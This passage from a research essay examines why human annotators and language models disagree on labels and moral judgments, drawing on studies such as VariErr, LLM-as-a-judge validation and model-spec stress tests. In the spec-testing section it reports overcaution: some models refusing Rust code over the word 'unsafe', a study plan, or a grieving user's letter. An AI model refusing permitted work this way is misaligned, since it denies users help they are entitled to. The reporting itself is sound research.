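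Noise corresponds to σ and stable disagreement to δ and ρ, but indeterminacy has no term of its own. If an annotator has no stable reading of an example, Chew and colleagues count this as difficulty (β), along with blurred photographs and dense technical prose. A large β could therefore mean that the developer should write clearer instructions, or that no instructions would help.

### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

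Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset designed to separate error from legitimate variation. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024, *VariErr NLI*) created it by giving four annotators 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The annotators decided whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves the question open, a task called natural language inference. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each.

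Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four people label items and give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The study counts a label as an error if none of the people who gave it endorsed their own reason in this second round.

In one pair of sentences, the first says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "true", one "false" and two "open". All four, including the annotator who wrote it, rejected the reason for "true". The annotator who wrote the reason for "false" also rejected it, so "false" counts as an error, even though two of the other three accepted the reason and a majority vote among them would have kept the label.

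Annotators endorsed 89 percent of their own reasons. Of the 878 different labels given to the sentence pairs, 129, or 15 percent, were errors. Agreement between annotators was initially 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the labels that the annotators who gave them no longer supported raised agreement to 0.50, and letting the other annotators decide which labels to keep raised it to 0.69. Part of the increase to 0.69 comes from the method itself, because people tend to reject labels they wouldn't have given, and deleting those labels makes the rest more uniform even if the deleted ones weren't mistaken.

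Each sentence pair in VariErr still had 1.5 labels on average after annotators had checked their own reasons, so error explains only some of the disagreement. A hundred crowd workers had labelled the same pairs in an earlier project. Of the 100 VariErr labels that the fewest crowd workers had chosen, only 35 were errors. Deleting all 100 as outliers would therefore remove 65 labels that at least one annotator still supported after rereading their reason.

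Withdrawing support doesn't prove that the original label was a slip. Annotators read everyone's reasons before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague's reason was better. An annotator who endorses an old reason also wouldn't necessarily choose the same label again. Someone can find the case for "open" sensible and still prefer "false" today, so VariErr can't provide a flip rate.

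### What the model found in VariErr

Chew and colleagues analysed these data under two definitions of error. The first treated the label whose reasons had received the most approval as correct and any other label as an error. The chance of error was about 18 percent on a typical sentence pair and 32 percent on a pair one standard deviation harder. It varied much less between annotators than between sentence pairs.

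The odds of error were nine times higher on ambiguous pairs. But Chew and colleagues call a pair ambiguous if annotators approved reasons for more than one label, and only one of those labels can be correct under this definition, so the result is nearly true by construction. They present it as descriptive rather than causal.

Chew and colleagues then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected their reason for it. By this measure, error rates hardly varied between sentence pairs but varied a lot between annotators. A typical annotator would reject about 7 percent of their own reasons, while one who was a standard deviation more self-critical would reject 21 percent. Chew and colleagues infer that disagreement mainly reflects stable differences between annotators. But this analysis measures how readily annotators reject their own reasons, which could differ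 even between two annotators who gave every sentence pair the same label.

A further analysis looked at who approved whose reasons, and split the variation into four parts:

| Source of variation in approval | Variance |
|---|---|
| The person judging the reason | 1.16 |
| The sentence pair | 0.94 |
| The particular combination of author and judge | 0.23 |
| The person who wrote the reason | 0.02 |

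Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators had several coherent ways of reading the sentences, and they rely heavily on the variance for combinations of author and judge. By their own formal criterion, however, individual readings dominate only if the variances for authors and combinations are much larger than the variance for sentence pairs, and they are much smaller. The large variance for judges could mean that some people approve of more reasons than others. In four of the 16 combinations, annotators judged their own reasons, and favouring those reasons would also produce variance among combinations. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much annotators vary is rough.

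Chew and colleagues say their method provides evidence of real differences in interpretation but does not prove them. They note that two annotators may regularly agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same training examples, and that disagreement may reflect differences in expertise.

### Why the same annotator has to label twice

The analysis scores each label in two "trials". The first checks whether the label matched the favoured one, and the second also considers whether the annotator who gave it still thought their reason made sense. The variation in errors between the trials shows how much the scoring rule matters. It appears to be session noise, but it can't show how much an annotator's answers change from day to day, because no annotator labelled the same sentence pair twice.

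No statistical method can extract session noise from single labels without further assumptions, because δᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼₜ always occur together. For yes-or-no labels, the problem is easy to see. Let P be the share of labels that say "harmful", and p the chance that a particular annotator says so. Then

P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total variation in the labels. On the right, the average of p(1 − p) measures how inconsistent people are with themselves and equals half the flip rate, while the variance of p measures stable differences between people.

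If 60 percent of annotators call a message harmful, the total variance is 0.24. With a flip rate of 10 percent, inconsistency accounts for 0.05 of this, or about a fifth, and stable disagreement accounts for the rest. With a flip rate of 48 percent, inconsistency accounts for all of it, leaving no stable disagreement. A developer who collects only one label per person can't tell these cases apart, because both produce the same 60 percent.

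Annotation projects rarely repeat questions. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy reviewed natural language processing research and found that few researchers report how well annotators agree with themselves. When Abercrombie and other colleagues had people label hate speech again after an interval, they matched their earlier labels less often than annotation projects implicitly assume.

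*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) uses annotators' self-agreement to estimate the label each would give most often if asked repeatedly. It then tests AI classifiers against these individual labels rather than the majority's label. A classifier for toxic comments scored 0.95 against the majority's labels but only 0.73 against the individual ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell because many people stably disagreed with the majority.

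A simplified version of the correction shows what it assumes. Suppose every annotator has a favoured label for each comment and gives the other label with probability e. If a share q of the labels say "toxic", then the share of annotators who favour "toxic" is

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If annotators mislabel comments 10 percent of the time (e) and 34 percent of the labels on a comment are "toxic" (q), the formula (q − e)/(1 − 2e) gives 30 percent as the share of annotators who favour "toxic". But if nobody has a view on a comment and everyone tosses a coin, q is 50 percent and the formula gives 50 percent, the same result as when annotators are firmly and evenly split. A researcher who applies one error rate to every comment will therefore mistake indeterminacy for stable disagreement. To avoid that, she needs repeated labels on the disputed comments themselves.

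### Fatigue and blank answers

Some disagreement comes from how a project is run. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement. In later batches, two of the annotators increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

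Passing influences are only one possible explanation for the drop in agreement from 0.98 to 0.65. The long gaps were mostly in the later batches, when the annotators, who were students, had deadlines and exams. And 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task on which people otherwise often disagreed about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. The annotators were supposed to work independently, but three people who labeled the same tweet within a minute may have been working together. Having each annotator relabel some old tweets would have shown how much their own labels changed.

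Blank answers can also look like disagreement. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two of the assistants named an emotion in well over a thousand passages each, but the third did so in only 184. If a researcher treats the blanks as "no emotion", the third assistant appears to disagree with the others about most of the book, even though that assistant gave no answer for those passages.

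Öhman and colleagues found that similar disagreement scores can also arise when a passage expresses two emotions at once, or when annotators draw the line between neighbouring emotions in different places. They also looked for these patterns in two larger datasets, one of which recorded how strongly each annotator thought an emotion was present. Those ratings made it possible to separate disagreement about whether a text is angry from disagreement only about how angry it is. The same distinction would help with the grieving husband. Two annotators who choose "slightly harmful" and "very harmful" may agree that the message is wrong, whereas an annotator who chooses "harmless" does not.

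### Which disputes discussion resolves

Annotators who disagree can also discuss their labels with each other. Schaekermann and colleagues tried this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018) on two text-classification tasks, one fairly objective and one subjective. Crowd workers who had chosen different labels exchanged arguments and could then revise their choices. Whether they reached agreement depended on how divided they had been, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they argued.

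Annotators might disagree about a chatbot's message because one of them took it for a joke. If the dispute ends when that annotator learns that the program sends a similar message every night, that suggests a misreading or missing information. But people also give in because they are outnumbered or want to finish. A researcher could check for this by asking each annotator again in private a few weeks later. Those who had only given in should often return to their first answer.

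A dispute that survives discussion is just as hard to interpret. It could be a stable disagreement between annotators with definite values. Or perhaps neither annotator's values settle the case, and each is defending the label they happened to pick first. Ariely and colleagues saw something similar when people stuck to an arbitrary first price they had set for listening to an unpleasant noise.

### From sentences to moral judgments

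Most of this evidence isn't about morality. VariErr concerns what follows from a sentence, and the Setswana and Hemingway studies concern sentiment and emotion. Gordon and colleagues' toxicity data and the hate-speech experiment are closer to moral judgment, because people who call a comment hateful usually also mean that it is morally wrong.

The mathematics applies to labels of any kind, so a moral annotation project also needs repeated labels to measure session noise. The effect sizes probably don't transfer, so we can't assume that 15 percent of moral labels are errors just because 15 percent of VariErr's were.

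VariErr's procedure may also work less well on moral questions. In language inference, the first sentence limits which reasons can make sense, and annotators can often see that they misread it when they gave an earlier reason. In the dispute about the chat program, though, the daughter's distress is a sensible reason to delete the program and the widower's comfort is a sensible reason to keep it, so annotators might endorse both indefinitely. The procedure would then find no errors, but it wouldn't show whether there is a definite answer about how to weigh the two reasons.

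The kidney experiments offer a better model for moral annotation. A developer could likewise show each annotator the same few obvious and few disputed cases in every session, and use how often annotators change their answers on the obvious cases as the baseline for error.

### When an annotator finds more than one label reasonable

When an annotator must choose exactly one label, her answer doesn't show whether she would have accepted another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the evaluation of AI systems. The paper uses "rating indeterminacy" to describe cases where a person could reasonably give an example more than one rating.

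This kind of indeterminacy is broader than a value giving no verdict. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction leaves out needed context, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. If annotators would agree once they knew whether the dead woman had consented to the program, the problem was a missing fact, and their values may still settle the case.

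An early version of the 2025 paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains step by step how people's views become recorded labels. Each annotator has a stable response set, which contains all the labels she would consistently endorse if she worked carefully. Let θ* be the share of annotators who have each possible response set. Two matrices, or tables of probabilities, turn θ* into the shares of recorded labels, O:

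O = F(Eθ*)

The error matrix E gives the chance that someone with one response set mistakenly reports another. The forced-choice matrix F gives the chance that someone who reports a given response set picks each label in it.

Suppose 100 annotators must say whether the chatbot's message is harmful, yes or no. There are three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. Assume that 10 percent of annotators slip and report one of the two wrong sets, each equally often, and that those who report both answers as reasonable choose yes half the time. Two very different populations then produce the same data:

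| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| **True response sets: only yes / only no / both** | 60 / 40 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 80 |
| **After slips: only yes / only no / both** | 56 / 39 / 5 | 22 / 5 / 73 |
| **Recorded labels: yes / no** | 58.5 / 41.5 | 58.5 / 41.5 |

In population A, some people accept only "yes" and the rest accept only "no". In population B, four fifths of people accept either answer, and nobody accepts only "no". Asking a million annotators instead of 100 would make the percentages more precise but would not distinguish the populations, even if the researcher knew both matrices exactly.

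Suppose that annotators make no errors and that those with the same response set choose from it with the same probabilities. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can then recover the share of annotators with each response set from forced choices if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each possible response set corresponds to exactly one of the options offered.

The recorded labels are not enough to determine the shares of the three response sets. The shares add up to 100 percent, so two are needed to work out the third, but the labels give only one number, the percentage who said yes. Adding a third option, "both answers are reasonable", gives the second number, provided that annotators always choose it when they accept both.

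The theorem concerns recovery in general, but some particular results are more informative. If all 100 annotators say yes, and people who accept both answers would sometimes say no, then hardly anyone can accept both. Divided labels rule out far less. If the researcher doesn't know how people choose when they accept both answers, a 60–40 split is even compatible with every annotator accepting both.

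Repeating the question would separate the two populations only if people in population B made a new choice each time instead of breaking ties by habit. Asking people directly for their response set avoids this problem.

### Choosing an AI judge

Developers increasingly replace human annotators with a language model, called a judge, that rates the outputs of other AI systems. They usually choose a judge by comparing its ratings with people's forced choices. This can lead them to choose the wrong judge, as an example adapted from Guerdan and colleagues shows.

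Suppose 40 percent of people accept only yes, 50 percent accept only no, and 10 percent accept both but answer no when they have to choose. The recorded labels are then 40 percent yes and 60 percent no. One candidate judge has the same response sets as these people but answers yes when it accepts both, so its labels are 50 percent yes and 50 percent no. A second judge never accepts only yes, accepts only no 60 percent of the time, and accepts both 40 percent of the time. It also answers yes when it accepts both, so its labels match the recorded ones perfectly. The developer would therefore pick the second judge, although the first reproduces people's views and differs only in how it breaks ties.

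In simulations, these tie-breaking habits usually affected the choice of judge more than annotators' slips did. All the candidates are compared with the same human labels, so slips in those labels often leave the ranking of the candidates intact. Tie-breaking changes both the human labels and the candidates' labels, sometimes in different directions. When the task was fully specified, one human rating per example led to judges as good as those chosen with three ratings per example on an underspecified task.

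In the published version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. They found that judges chosen by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by response sets. The loss should be smaller when annotators rarely accept more than one label.

Forced choice can also distort estimates of how much offensive content a system produces. The early version of the paper examined online comments for which the available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. Guerdan and colleagues calculated how the results would change if some of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". Raising the assumed share of such people from zero to 5 percent doubled the proportion of comments that counted as toxic. Nobody measured the true share, and the effect on ordinary comments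 would probably be smaller because the researchers deliberately sampled comments on which annotators disagreed. Still, a developer who reports one toxicity rate from such data is assuming something about what "hard to say" meant.

Response sets need interpretation too, because they record which labels an annotator finds reasonable, not what her own values imply. Ana might be sure that the chatbot's message is harmful but also accept "not harmful", because she can see why a sensible person would choose it. Another annotator might accept both because she wants to know more about the husband. The developer has to find out why an annotator accepts both labels, just as he does when people decline to choose between two patients. He could add the missing context and then ask which label, if any, is the annotator's own view. If she knows everything relevant about the case, still accepts both labels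 and has no view of her own, her value may give no verdict, or she may not yet have worked out what the verdict is.

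## Disagreement among language models on unfamiliar moral questions

A researcher can ask a language model the same moral question a thousand times in an afternoon, reword it, and compare the answers with those of a dozen other models. If models disagreed on the questions that human values leave open, this would be an easy way to find those questions. But models' answers also vary for reasons unrelated to human values.

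Suppose a researcher asks several models whether a company should delete a chat program that imitates a dead woman. A model may change its answer when she asks again or rewords the prompt, or when the developer releases a new version. Models from different developers may also disagree.

### Asking one model again

When a model gives a one-word answer, it computes a probability for each word and the software picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance matters. If d is the model's lean towards yes and T is the temperature, the chance of a yes is

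p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

This is almost the lean-and-disturbance model, with temperature in place of the passing disturbances, except that the researcher sets the temperature. A model that answers yes 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 will answer yes 89 percent of the time at 0.4 and every time at 0. Its flip rate falls from 42 percent to 19 percent to zero, although the model has not changed. A flip rate between samples therefore means little unless we know the temperature.

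Models give fairly consistent verdicts when asked the same moral question repeatedly at the usual settings. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. At a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96 percent of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 87 percent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five newer models about 100 scenarios three times each, and no model's yes-or-no verdict varied on more than seven scenarios. Answers vary more on finer scales. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had models rate the quality of texts on five- and ten-point scales, and even the most consistent models gave their own most common rating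 only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

### Rewording the prompt

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also edited the dilemmas. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, and they seem to have had a real effect, at least on GPT-4.1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat these changes as noise, because a model's three verdicts did not all match on 8.3 percent of the unedited dilemmas. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 7.5 percent comes from comparing one new verdict on each edited dilemma with the most common of the three earlier ones. Chance alone would produce a difference in that comparison roughly one to two thirds as often as three verdicts fail to match. For GPT-4.1 this comes to between 1.3 and 2.6 percent, while small edits changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts.

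Retelling a dilemma from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24 percent of verdicts. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a neutral report is better evidence than a narrator's own account. Changes caused only by different instructions are harder to defend. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 23 percent of verdicts, and so did moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. These tests used a smaller sample with a higher share of fragile verdicts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the others.

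A model can also seem to change its judgment because it favours a particular word. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, while people were not. Such a model could answer "no" both when asked whether the company should delete the program and when asked whether it should keep it. The models also had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Cheung and colleagues suggest that both biases come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, in which case these reversals do not indicate how hard the case is.

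Madur's models, tested in April 2026, were more consistent. Each changed its verdict on at most one of ten pairs of equivalent scenarios, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Telling a model which ethical theory to follow doesn't guarantee consistency. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that models contradicted their earlier answers on nearly identical scenarios even when prompted to keep one ethical stance.

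*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the earliest large survey, offers a useful way to separate the effects of wording from those of sampling. It tested 28 models on a set of scenarios called MoralChoice. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, annotators had confirmed that one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian rather than hitting her. In 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions had a serious drawback, as when a mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. For the high-ambiguity scenarios, the researchers relied on their own judgment that neither action was clearly preferable.

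They put each question in six forms, sampled several answers to each, and measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and, for two answers, 1 if it splits evenly. The total then has two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within a form + inconsistency between forms

Two models might each choose to help the mother half the time, but one always helps under three wordings of the question and always refuses under the other three, while the other splits evenly under all six. The first model's uncertainty comes entirely from the wording. Only the second looks undecided about the case itself, and its even split may just reflect evenly divided training text.

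Most models were uncertain in the high-ambiguity scenarios, but seven, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, typically favoured one action by about 80 to 20.

### New versions of a model

A model's verdict may change between versions only because the developer changed the training data, the feedback or a safety rule, whereas a person who reverses her verdict between January and March may have reconsidered the case.

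Moral judgments can change greatly from one version of a model to the next. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians with an effect of 0.7, and the next favoured pedestrians by the same amount. This means the rate of sparing pedestrians rose from roughly 15 percent to roughly 85 percent. GPT-4, however, hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024.

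The models had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling such options "(A)" and "(B)" can change a model's answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Some apparent changes between versions may therefore be changes in how a model handles labels.

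Developers can also make a model reason before it answers, without retraining it. In Madur's experiment, reasoning first changed 1 percent of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 wrote about 80 times as much reasoning text as Claude.

### Twelve models and one written rule

Developers train models partly on specifications, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for faults in these documents.

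Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in Claude's conversations with users, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three models write a user request for each pair that no answer could satisfy without compromising one of the two values. The models then wrote two more versions of each request, in which the user clearly favoured one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, which Zhang and colleagues reduced to about 300,000 distinct ones.

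Twelve models responded: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and each model's response was matched to a point on this scale. The standard deviation of the twelve numbers was calculated for each of the two values, and the larger one was the disagreement score. A score of 1.5 or more counted as high. For example, six models at 1 and six at 4 would give a score of exactly 1.5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

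One user whose father had died asked for a letter in the father's voice, with his nickname for his child and his favourite sayings. Three Claude models declined to write as the father, unlike the other nine models. The request is similar to Ana's case, but the models' disagreement doesn't show that human values leave the case open. The score also used only one response from each model, and the Claude models might have answered differently on another day.

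Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated each response, and a response failed if most of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type.

| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
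|---|---|---|---|
| **All five responses pass** | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| **At least one fails** | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| **All five fail** | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The middle row is unsurprising, since five different responses have more chances to break a rule than five similar ones. The bottom row is more informative because variety should make it more likely that at least one response complies, yet all five failed 4.6 times as often when OpenAI's models disagreed. For those models, the rate rose more than 13-fold, from 0.7 percent of the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7 percent of those with the most. If one evaluator's objection is enough to fail a response, the rate for the most disputed scenarios is 49.4 percent.

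Some of these failures come from contradictions in the specification, which tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold risky information. If a researcher asks for information that could be misused, a model may break one principle by answering and the other by refusing. Disagreement makes a contradiction more likely, but it rarely proves one. Even where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, at least one response passed in about 95 percent of scenarios.

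The evaluators also interpreted the specification differently. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of them agreed 68 to 77 percent of the time, and their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in strictness, since Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48 percent of responses and the other two failed about 36 percent each. But Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and attribute most of them to different interpretations. In one, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it as inaccurate because it left out established theories.

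### Why a gap in a rule is not a gap in human values

A written rule can fail to settle a case that people would settle easily. Its writers may have overlooked the case, or included two principles that conflict only in unusual circumstances. They can fix the rule by adding a sentence. If OpenAI prohibited its models from ever writing in the voice of a dead person, all five might refuse the letter to the grieving child, but people would be as divided or undecided about such letters as before.

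A rule can also be written to permit several responses. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. Every response passed, because the specification leaves open how helpful a refusal must be. Most people would presumably prefer a refusal that includes safer alternatives.

Searching for disagreement can also miss a faulty rule, because models sometimes agree despite the fault. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this conflicts with the specification's instruction to present views from across the range of opinion.

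No people judged any of these scenarios, so the study can't show where human values are indeterminate. Its results concern how other models interpret one company's document.

### How models compare with people

Larger models come closer to the average human answers on the Moral Machine. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations and measured how far each one's nine effects were from those of the site's human visitors. The distance was typically 21 percent smaller for a model ten times as large, and it varied less among large models.

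This may not hold for other moral questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each major developer's more capable models deviated further from a representative sample of American adults. That study used dilemmas about concerns such as loyalty and compared the models with only one human sample. Models can therefore become more like one group of people on some questions while becoming less like another group on others.

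Matching a human average is also an odd goal for a single model. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-4 spared humans over pets with an effect above 0.9, or at least 95 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for people. The model looks more extreme than people, but the human average doesn't show how consistent each person was.

A model's verdict can also depend on the language of the question. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) translated 460 self-driving-car dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models, now several generations old. Few of the models were close to human preferences overall. How close they were varied significantly between languages, but they did not do clearly worse in less widely used ones. If a model gives one verdict in German and another in Swahili, it may be sensitive to translation,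 or it may have learned from communities that firmly disagree. In the second case, the variation would reflect stable disagreement between people, even though it comes from a single model.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas with the full range of human verdicts. They used 1,618 rewritten posts from the same Reddit forum and asked each model about each post as many times as people had commented on it. Models matched people well when nearly all commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, so these models typically split about 84 to 16, usually in favour of "acceptable".

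Each commenter gave only one verdict, and a model with one steady answer to a divisive question may resemble a single person with a firm view. Russo and colleagues also offered no option to decline to judge. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "unknown" or "hard to say" to questions of legal philosophy, and the models chose these answers more often on questions where human annotators agreed less. Some of the apparent decisiveness of the models in Russo and colleagues' study may therefore come from having to give a verdict on divisive questions.

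### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Language models mostly don't reach their answers independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a question has a settled answer. In the high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 gave very similar answers, with correlations of at least 0.75. All four favoured refusing to help the dying mother end her life, a question on which many people firmly disagree and others have no settled view. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.75), the four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent respondents. This assumes that their answers aren't correlated because they all found the correct one.

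Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused this convergence. Pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, may contribute too. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with every combination of two sets of feedback and two training methods. They then tested how the models balanced honesty and kindness, for example when commenting on a friend's bad cake. The starting model seemed to have a larger lasting effect than the feedback or the method. Models pretrained on similar text may therefore reach similar verdicts even if their developers didn't intend it.

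Newer models still agree with each other more than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models gave the same ethical verdict 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for human annotators, though they distributed their reasons differently. Models may also argue in similar ways. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models, unlike people, justified their answers to six very different dilemmas in almost the same way.

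Disagreement can also mislead, because models sometimes disagree about cases that few people would find morally difficult. In one low-ambiguity MoralChoice scenario, a basketball player can fake a foul to gain a free throw. Annotators clearly preferred playing fairly, but at least seven of the 28 models strongly favoured faking the foul. Zhang and colleagues found that some models refused to write code because it used a feature that the programming language Rust calls "unsafe". Claude 4 Opus refused to suggest a study plan for synthetic biology because of an additional safety filter, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which lacked the filter, did not refuse.

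A small set of disputed questions can also look more significant than it is. Madur's five models agreed unanimously on 79 of the 100 scenarios, and their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, but Madur chose those 21 because the models disagreed on them. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed on each of these scenarios. A single dissenter leaves six pairs in agreement and a three-to-two split leaves four, so about 15 of the 21 disputes had only one dissenter. When the models reasoned first, the average rose to 6.7 pairs. This rise doesn't show that reasoning resolves moral disputes. Agreement across all 100 scenarios barely changed, so the models must have begun to disagree on some of the other 79.

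### Can models predict where people waver?

Model disagreement could still be useful if it predicted which questions people answer differently from one day to the next. No published study seems to have measured this.

The closest evidence comes from political texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 earlier studies, for instance by whether a passage was about taxes. They measured disagreement among the models as 2P(1 − P), where P is the share of models that answered yes. This averaged about 0.08 on texts that the students classified unanimously and about 0.25 on texts they disagreed on, roughly what two dissenters among the 13 models would produce. Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that the models disagreed on.

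Much of this disagreement came from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions for one task, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models agreed more with the students. Each student classified each text only once under each set of instructions, so the results don't show whether model disagreement predicts that individual students will waver or only that they will stably disagree with each other.

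Variation within one model seems to be a weaker guide. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a model's ratings of chatbot responses with the spread of human ratings. The two were weakly correlated on some qualities, such as helpfulness, and uncorrelated on others, such as verbosity. For moral questions, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model tended to change its verdict after edits on the same dilemmas where its verdict varied between samples, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49, but this only relates a model's variation to its own instability.

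*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares models with two rounds of human votes on 100 dilemmas, the first intuitive and the second more deliberate. Individual models agreed with the intuitive vote 62 to 88 percent of the time, and with the deliberate vote about as often. The dilemmas on which the two votes differ would be a natural place to look for disagreement among models, though many individual changes don't show up in the majority vote.

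A direct test would need about 60 new cases to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35. The researcher should write the cases herself and keep them offline, since models have been trained on many discussions of trolley problems. Some cases should be easy, to provide a baseline, and all should be about the same length. She would ask 200 people about every case in four sessions several weeks apart. For each case, their answers would show how often people change their judgment (the flip rate) and, separately, how much they consistently disagree with each other.

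Before looking at the human answers, a researcher would put the cases to ten models from different developers, using six wordings of each case and sampling 20 answers per wording at a fixed temperature. She could then calculate how much each model's answers vary between samples and wordings, and how much the models' average answers differ from each other. The models would have to predict how often people change their answers better than a single human survey does, because asking 200 people once is also fairly cheap.

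If differences between models predicted stable disagreement among people but not flip rates, they could help identify the questions that divide people but not the ones people are unsure about. If they did predict flip rates, researchers could use them to choose cases for the slower tests on people. Researchers would have to recheck the correlation with each new generation of models, because a change in training could remove it even if people's values stayed the same.

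## From unstable judgments to indeterminate values

Suppose Ana has judged the chat program in twenty sessions, rested and unhurried, and has said "delete" in about half of them. To conclude that respect for the dead gives no verdict on the program, a researcher needs four premises:

1. Ana's judgments on the case vary.
2. Noise, misreading and bias don't explain the variation.
3. The variation would survive ideal reflection.
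4. If ideal reflection yields no single verdict on a case, the value gives none.

Asking Ana the same question repeatedly is enough to show that her judgments vary. Experiments can do much to rule out noise, misreading and bias as explanations, for instance by showing that she rarely changes her answer on an easy case of the same length. But they only rule out explanations that someone has thought to test.

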